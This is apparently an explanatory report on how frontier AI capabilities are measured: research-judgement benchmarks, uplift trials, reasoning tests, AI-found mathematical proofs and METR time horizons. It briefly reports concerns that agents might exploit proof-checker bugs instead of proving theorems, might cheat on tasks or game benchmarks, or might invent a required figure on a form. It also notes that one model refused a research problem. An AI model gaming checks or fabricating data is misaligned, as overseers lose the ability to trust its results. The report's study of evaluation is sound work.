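Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably more efficient than the best experts, but how much more is uncertain. It refused one of the eight problems. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, the rule for counting hours can exaggerate a lead, because the weaker attempt always counts as having used its whole budget. For example, an expert who found their best solution after 25 hours and then spent 15 hours on failed ideas counts as having needed 40 hours.

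The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

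*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, while other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on other kinds of test, did little better than chance.

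With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do worse when both proposals answer the same question because they give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, even though a proposal that answers it perfectly may not be worth carrying out.

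The two results are compatible partly because a system in TasteVal sees a score after each experiment and can drop an idea that isn't working, while in TASTE it has to judge a plan that nobody has carried out. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this feedback matters by withholding the scores on four of their problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, but both were in the expected direction.

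The benchmarks also define success differently. TasteVal measures how well the solution works, while TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability q and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

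q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which makes q about 0.87. A model with perfect judgement would then score about 87%, and one that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Independent mistakes by the experts therefore can't explain why the models did so badly. Shared mistakes might. If safety researchers all favoured a fashionable method that didn't work, they would agree with one another, and a model that saw through the fashion would lose marks.

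TasteVal is the stronger evidence because a working solution is hard to dispute, but it covers a narrower kind of judgement. A laboratory could reasonably let a system like Opus 5.5 choose the next experiment on a problem with a clear score, but neither benchmark gives it much reason to let the system choose the problem. Judgement is what would turn the system from an adviser into a colleague who sets part of the agenda, and so far the evidence for that change is limited to work where the system can quickly find out whether it was right.

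### Measuring the help and not the knowledge

None of the scores above measures what happens when a person uses the system, which officials need to know for many decisions. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other available help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to misuse. They define harmful capability uplift as how much an advanced model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already enable. They argue that it should be a core measure of AI safety, and criticise current safety evaluations for emphasising fixed benchmarks, third-party ratings and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

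An uplift trial works much like a trial of a new drug. Researchers assign people to two groups at random. One group does a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, and the other has the AI system as well. In the simplest case,

uplift = share who succeed with the AI system − share who succeed without it

This formula doesn't include how much the system knows. If a model can recite a thousand facts that anyone can find in a library, its uplift from those facts may be close to zero. A model that knows less but can spot a beginner's mistake might provide a lot. Uplift can be negative if people follow bad advice when they would otherwise have looked up the right answer.

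Uplift also depends on the user. Suppose a system raises a beginner's chance of finishing a job from 5% to 25%, and a specialist's from 90% to 91%. The system's knowledge is the same in both cases, but the uplift is 20 percentage points for the beginner and 1 for the specialist. Testing the model alone would not produce either figure. An official worried about what untrained people could do, as is often the case with thresholds for biological and chemical risk, needs the beginner's figure, while a ministry that wants to know whether the system would help its senior engineers needs the specialist's.

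The "other available help" needs a fixed definition. By late 2026, an ordinary web search may return an AI-written answer, and anyone can download a capable model. If evaluators compare each new system only with the one before it, they can miss a large gain made up of ten small ones. They should probably keep one comparison group without any AI and add a second with whatever people currently use.

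The main objection to uplift trials is that they are slow, expensive and soon out of date. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers need about 290 people in each group. If each of those 580 people worked for a 40-hour week at $119 an hour, the rate that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, wages alone would come to about $2.8 million. Beginners would cost less but need more time. A company may also release its model before a trial can finish. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released the model to the public about three weeks later, on 17 November. By the end of a trial lasting several months, people may have moved on to a newer system or become better at using the old one.

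Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out a dangerous task in a trial, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. The less the two tasks resemble each other, the less the results show about the dangerous one.

These objections are strong enough to rule out a full trial before every release, but benchmark scores still can't replace trials. A reasonable compromise is to run a trial occasionally and use it to interpret cheaper tests. If a trial finds little uplift for beginners from a model that scores 60% on a written laboratory test, a similar model that scores 61% probably doesn't need its own trial. This works only as long as the new model helps people in the same way as the old one. A model that could watch a beginner's hands through a camera and correct their technique would need a new trial, even if its written score were the same.

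## Reasoning about unfamiliar problems

In AI measurement, reasoning means working out a correct answer from the facts of a problem without already having that answer. This definition concerns only the result, so an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether anything inside the machine resembles human thought. It is difficult to tell whether a language model already had the answer, because it was trained on a large part of what people have published, which may include a solution to the same problem or a very similar one.

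### Telling reasoning from recall

Suppose a teacher asks when two trains heading towards each other will meet. Anna remembers this exact question and writes down the answer. Ben remembers the method for such questions and puts in the numbers. Carla has never seen such a question, but works out that the gap between the trains must shrink at the sum of their speeds. All three give the same answer. Ben has done some reasoning, but only Carla has reasoned about an unfamiliar problem.

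Researchers call Anna's kind of success memorisation. Success on problems that differ from the training examples is generalisation. The teacher can tell the pupils apart by altering the question. New numbers will catch Anna out, and if one train now stops for ten minutes, Ben may be stuck as well. For an AI system, the evaluator can calculate

memorisation gap = share of original problems solved − share of altered problems solved

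A system that solves 90% of the original problems and 70% of the altered ones has a gap of 20 points. The altered problems may simply be harder, so people should be tested on both sets too. If people's scores fall by 5 points, the other 15 points of the system's drop still need an explanation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a well-known test of this kind in 2024, using school word problems. Models' scores fell when the researchers changed only the numbers, and fell by as much as 65% when they added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were small. Some models subtracted those five kiwis from the total. The test is still well designed, but the result is out of date because nearly all of those models came before a major change in training.

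### Training on answers that a computer can check

In its first training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so it learns to imitate how people write out solutions, wrong ones included. Since 2024 companies have added a large second stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version in January 2025, and it works roughly like this:

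1. The model receives a problem with a known answer, such as a question from a mathematics competition.
2. It writes several attempts, each with its working and a final answer.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't judge the reasoning in between.
4. The training software adjusts the network so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failed ones less so.

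The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight attempts are right, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Trainers therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves, and as the model improves, it can learn from harder ones.

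During this training, DeepSeek's model began to write much longer working and go back over its steps, although nobody had shown it how. Its score on a difficult competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Longer working also means more computation, because the network runs again for every token it writes. A user can buy more of it by letting the model write for longer or make more attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

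1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer. This takes almost no effort with a checker, but without one the user has 300 answers, of which about three are right.

According to Epoch AI, experiments with longer computation tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 3 points, gaining 30 points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation. That can be impractical at first but become affordable as prices fall. Nobody knows the best way to use the computation either, and one long chain of reasoning may be less efficient than several agents that divide up the problem.

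### Whether models only interpolate

Critics in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together likely words without understanding them. The version of the argument that matters for testing is that models learn by fitting their training data, so they can fill in the gaps between examples they have seen (interpolation) but cannot go beyond them. If so, they will succeed only on problems close to something in the data and fail on anything really new.

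The claim that models only fit existing data was a fair description of the first stage of training. It describes reinforcement learning less well, because there the model learns from its own attempts, including solutions that no person ever wrote. Critics had a good reply in a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which gave models many attempts at the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. With enough attempts, the models solved at least as many problems without reinforcement learning as with it. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good answers more frequent without producing new ones.

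That finding is less damaging than it sounds. A small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete a long argument, and a success that comes once in tens of thousands of attempts is too rare for anyone to wait for.

Taken literally, the claim that models cannot go beyond their examples is false. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun pointed out in 2021 that when data have hundreds of dimensions, as photographs do, almost every new example falls outside the region the training examples enclose, so a program that recognises a new photograph is already extrapolating. Critics must mean something looser, perhaps that a model can't solve a problem when its training data contain no method for it.

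François Chollet designed the puzzle set ARC-AGI in 2019 to test roughly that. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rules use only simple notions such as symmetry and counting, but nearly every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles helps little. For years the results supported the critics. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling. OpenAI had trained o3 on public puzzles from the same set, which share the test puzzles' format, but not on the test puzzles themselves.

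The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player must work out even the goal. In March 2026 the leading systems scored below 1%. Later that year GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

Epoch AI keeps another test secret so that nobody can train for it. The test uses puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game that Epoch AI does not name. AI systems have improved at them even though their developers probably never trained them on the game. On MirrorCode, a test of writing large software packages from scratch, systems do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI concludes that the reasoning of AI systems is "already quite flexible".

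A critic can answer that the secret game resembles known games and that rare languages resemble common ones. There is no agreed measure of how far a problem lies from the training data, so critics can give this answer whenever a model succeeds, and the argument yields no predictions. To make it testable, its defenders would have to name in advance a problem that models can't solve.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

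The Riemann hypothesis was the nearest thing to such a problem. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. After earlier successes, one could still ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. A week before the proof, forecasters expected it in 2035.

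Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and places all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to x strays from its expected value. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out that, if the hypothesis held, the error would be less than

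√x · ln x / 8π

for all but small x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate can then be wrong by at most 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with Claude, and the human share was substantial. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about curves. That method depends on counting a zero several times over, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge found a simpler setting in which two ideas made up for this and steered the work towards a similar setting for the primes. Claude then did most of the rest, including steps in fields that Alpöge says he has not mastered. AI had already come part of the way: Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions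 an earlier AI proof that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line. (The title is a joke at the expense of the phrase.)

Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, without an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions: the formal statement must say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

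The last condition needed extra care in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this without being asked, but had built a checker with a proof that it cannot accept false proofs. That checker and several others, written separately in different programming languages, all accepted the Riemann proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic to accept the result.

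The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involved much less human help. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting each of n variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. With 50 variables there are about a quadrillion combinations. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. If δ were 0.1, ten more variables would double that minimum. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no such δ exists. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. Staff then worked with Claude on the presentation, and a Lean version confirms the result. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar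 result.

OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) will not make anyone's computer run faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The refutation matters because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis.

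The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about quantum computers, fell in between. Suppose a quantum algorithm reads T bits of its input and answers yes or no. The probability of a yes is then a polynomial in the input bits, with degree d of at most 2T. By the theorem, unless this polynomial is nearly constant, some bit has an influence on it of at least about 1/d⁶. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then find and read the next influential one, until the answer hardly depends on the rest. So for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one on most random inputs. Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this doesn't affect Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers, because its input is far from random.

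*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with its own research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model. *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the system had a full proof on the third day and then improved it twice. AI wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof. David Turturean, who had built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. Specialists also read and understood this proof, and four of them wrote their own exposition. Aaronson doesn't know how much the startup's software added to what the model could do alone.

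### What would count as a new idea

In August 2026, Epoch AI asked whether AI could come up with "new ideas". Based on what mathematicians had said, it cautiously answered that AI's insights so far were all of a kind that people regularly have. Within about three months, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's answer, because a famous theorem can be proved by combining enough ordinary insights in the right order.

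Absence from the literature is too easy a standard for calling an idea new, since almost any long proof contains steps that nobody has written down before. A stricter standard is that experts who knew all the existing methods would not have found the idea in a reasonable time. One could also wait to see whether other people use the idea to solve other problems. Mathematicians usually judge ideas this way in the end, though it can take decades.

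To turn the standard about experts into a test, an evaluator can give specialists a theorem's statement and ask how they would attack it, then reveal the AI system's proof one hint at a time until they can finish it themselves. If the only hint they need is "try Stepanov's method", they already had most of the idea. If they are still lost after seeing most of the proof, it probably contains something they would not have thought of. The evaluator has to run the test before the specialists learn the proof elsewhere.

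No such test exists for the autumn results, so the evidence is indirect. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture given some more years, which fits Epoch AI's August view well. The Riemann proof fits it in part, because it has a known precedent and a human chose the direction. But the argument also needs a substitute for Stepanov's repeated counting, and Claude proposed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this proposal to astonish mathematicians. The people who checked the proof also say it contains "new ideas" that still need explaining.

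The strongest case against the August view may be a less famous result. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, where ω is 3 for the school method. Many experts were extremely confident that the best possible value was 2, but OpenAI's AI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had doubted the value was 2 but never expected proving that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science. Most experts thought the result was false, so the insights behind it are not ones that experts regularly have.

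An idea that is rare among people can also be common among AI models. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjecture from the 1970s, that two classes of algebraic problems called VP and VNP differ. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives different bounds for the two proofs, which suggests that neither was copied from the other. If two companies' models find such a proof at about the same time, after people had failed for more than forty years, the idea was probably not a lucky accident, and any third company with an equally good model could have found it too.

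Epoch AI's description was reasonable in August but is probably out of date now. How outdated it is depends on proofs that hardly anyone has understood yet.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Mathematics is unusual because answers can be checked almost perfectly and with almost no effort. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most work that officials care about, such as deciding where to build a flood barrier, can't be tested that way. Epoch AI thinks systems may now be getting better at everything at once, but also that progress may level off much earlier where answers are hard to verify.

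Some evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it is clear. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, one of which settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for many years, compares the text in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) to something written by a person on psychedelics, full of references to earlier work whose purpose it doesn't explain. Claude produced more than 250,000 pages of ordinary text on the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Alpöge thought them too unreadable to publish. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a guide written with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages by 22 November and still left thirteen assumptions to prove. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*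 calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise the work of understanding them.

Shortening the proof went much better. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, and Rubinstein confirmed that the short version proves the same theorems. A computer can count lines and check validity, so the system could measure its progress. This may explain the better result, and it would fit the weak results of models that had to choose between untested research proposals. But it's also possible that companies haven't tried very hard to train models to explain proofs.

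An official should therefore ask how quickly and reliably a system could detect its own errors, both in the test and on the job. If the answers differ, a high test score is weak evidence of how well the system would do the job. Evaluators can measure the difference by withholding the checker on some tasks, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with their scores.

Unsolved problems are the best protection against memorisation, because no answer exists to leak. Epoch AI uses them in FrontierMath: Open Problems, choosing problems with a reasonable chance of needing new ideas. However, the only human baseline is that nobody has solved them, and a failure means little when the problem may be impossible. A list of 372 solved problems doesn't give a success rate unless the company says how many its models tried. Evaluators should name the problems and the computing budget beforehand and publish the failures.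 Even when a computer has checked a success, a person needs to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. When Szeider checked OpenAI's refutation, the Lean statement was sound but gave a weaker bound than the paper did.

When an answer can't be checked right away, evaluators can sometimes wait to see whether it was right. For example, they can ask a system to forecast a policy's effects and compare the forecast with what happened a year later, though by then the system will be out of date. When waiting isn't an option, evaluators need experts to judge the answers without knowing which came from a machine. Several experts should judge some of the same answers independently, because a system's score means little if the experts can't agree.

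## Agency and the length of work done without supervision

A car owner tells an AI assistant to renew the insurance before Friday, then goes on holiday. The assistant needs the capability to fill in an insurer's form correctly. It also needs agency, the capacity to pursue a goal through its own actions over time, because it has to compare quotes, try again tomorrow if a website is down and notice when an offer has expired. Its autonomy, or how far it acts without human direction or approval, is largely up to the owner, who can let it pay or make it ask first. Its propensity, meaning what it tends to do, affects whether it writes to the owner or makes up a number when the form requires a yearly mileage it hasn't been given.

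A system can have very different levels of capability, agency and autonomy. A model that answers single questions in a chat window may be highly capable but has hardly any chance to exercise agency. A bank that lets a simple program trade shares all night gives it a great deal of autonomy, though the program has almost no agency.

Companies disagree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which a language model must direct its own process and its use of tools. A thermostat arguably meets OpenAI's definition, since it keeps the house warm with no further instructions, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's because it has no language model.

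### Four dimensions and three machines

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of agents from computer science in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and find four properties behind them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. None of the four requires a machine to have beliefs or desires. Each has a scale from 0 to 5, and three of the scales describe their levels directly:

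| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as its user dictates | no goal | no task in any field |
| 1 | one automated task | one goal, pursued directly | one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | several tasks, with a person ready to take over | one goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | a family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | a goal split into subgoals | several fields that need different mental abilities |
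| 4 | all tasks in certain circumstances | many subgoals to balance and put in order | most fields of human mental work |
| 5 | all tasks, without oversight | sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | all human mental work |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its surroundings and whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people) or physical. A small effect on physical surroundings and a moderate effect on mediated ones both rate 3.

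Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated only the Go program AlphaGo, two chatbots from 2022 and 2024, and a Waymo self-driving car. A plain reading of their scales would put three other machines roughly here:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding agent that works on a copy of the code | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Personal assistant with spending rights | 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 |

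The thermostat scores higher than the coding agent on efficacy because it heats a real room, while the agent works on a copy of the code that can be reset. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy scale only as a rough guide, so this odd result matters less than the thermostat's low autonomy score. The autonomy scale mixes how much a system does with how closely a person has to watch it. The thermostat gets a 1 because it has one automated task, but it runs for years with nobody watching, which sounds more like a 4 or 5.

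The assistant's efficacy is hard to classify. When it pays a bill, it does so without a human intermediary, so its surroundings aren't mediated. But it moves no tangible object, so its surroundings aren't physical in the framework's sense either. Much of what AI agents do fits neither category.

The assistant's ratings also depend on what its owner allows. If the owner starts requiring their approval for every payment, the assistant's autonomy and efficacy both drop, even though the model has not changed. For most purposes, it is more useful to treat autonomy as a permission, as Morris and colleagues do, than as a capacity, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it. A regulator would have to rate each product as people use it, because one model can have several very different profiles.

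Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by comparing the length of the tasks a system completes with the effort people need to complete them. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which works like this:

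1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or longer.
2. Skilled professionals do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for 2 hours and 8 hours, that is 4 hours). Some tasks have only an expert's estimate.
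3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(H / t)))

where t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose H is 20 hours and β is 0.6. The agent then succeeds on 65% of 10-hour tasks and 35% of 40-hour tasks, and its horizon for 80% success is about 4 hours.

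Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's figures for November 2026. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. (The two end points alone would imply 4.2 months, but the tasks changed in between.)

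METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon might do 27 hours of human work in an afternoon. An agent can also run for a long time without doing anything difficult, as the one that published an iPhone app did while it waited for Apple. Time horizons therefore don't measure how long agents work unsupervised, which needs a separate measurement.

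### Objections to the time horizon

Many of the objections concern the choice of tasks, and METR makes several of them itself. Its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The people who set the times had no background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and an experienced employee might do in much less. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

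*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen its models' measured time horizons by training them on hacking contests. It says that the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the range from two to four hours rested on six tasks, most of them from such contests. METR has since added many tasks, which makes the measure harder to game.

The November update also includes work that a program can't grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to those tasks.

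Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use among their own staff. An extrapolated horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which Naam finds is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for 80% success on its internal work. This implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes.

Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which Naam derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from METR's tests. METR's own November figure of 27 hours was for 50% success. If the figure for 80% is a fifth of that, it is still about 27 times as long as 12 minutes. Impossible requests, which Naam discusses, may also contribute to the gap. If a fifth of real requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect system couldn't exceed 80% success at any length, and a slightly imperfect one would have no 80% horizon.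 Even so, Naam is probably right that a horizon measured on clean tasks is a poor guide to an ordinary day's work.

The 50% mark is an average across tasks, but it is easily misread as an even chance of success on each one. In METR's data, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third, and a user with a particular job doesn't know which third it belongs to.

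A 50% success rate is also far too low for most unsupervised work. In the example above, the curve would give an agent with a 50% horizon of 20 hours a 99% horizon of about 6 minutes. That figure is unreliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It does expect higher levels of reliability to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same pace. If so, agents will eventually do long tasks reliably, but that could take a fairly long time.

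By early 2026 METR was running short of long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and decided in March that this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, though the harder tasks may have lowered that figure. With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

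*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, tasks that are long enough today will be too short within months.

The human times are also a weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the growth rate stays the same.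 An error that grows with task length would change the rate. METR may have introduced such an error by finding stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

Some critics wonder whether the exponential trend in time horizons comes from measuring them in hours. Hours have a true zero, so one task can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, since capability has no agreed interval scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose about as METR assumes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it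 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

Some of the early growth was easy to achieve. The later growth can't have the same explanation, because the best models' time horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025. The doubling time seems a fair description of progress on checkable software work, and it is more reliable than any single time-horizon estimate.

### Judging whole projects

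The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that people have already been paid to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An AI agent does the whole project, and evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

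When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, with better scaffolds than in earlier tests. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for the new model at high effort, or about 99 projects, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance alone could move the top score by about 6 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the new model's 20-point lead.

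The index and the time horizon can give very different impressions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which makes it seem like a competent colleague, but it matched the professional on only 4.17% of the freelance projects.

Part of the reason is that the index covers many kinds of remote work, while METR's tasks are mostly about software, where companies have a ready supply of checkable problems for training. The standard of success also differs. A program checks whether the work on METR's tasks meets stated conditions, but a client can reject work that meets every condition in the brief and still looks amateurish. The software maintainers who reviewed AI-written repairs for METR applied a standard like the client's. A project also has several parts, and one bad part can spoil it, so an agent's small errors compound.

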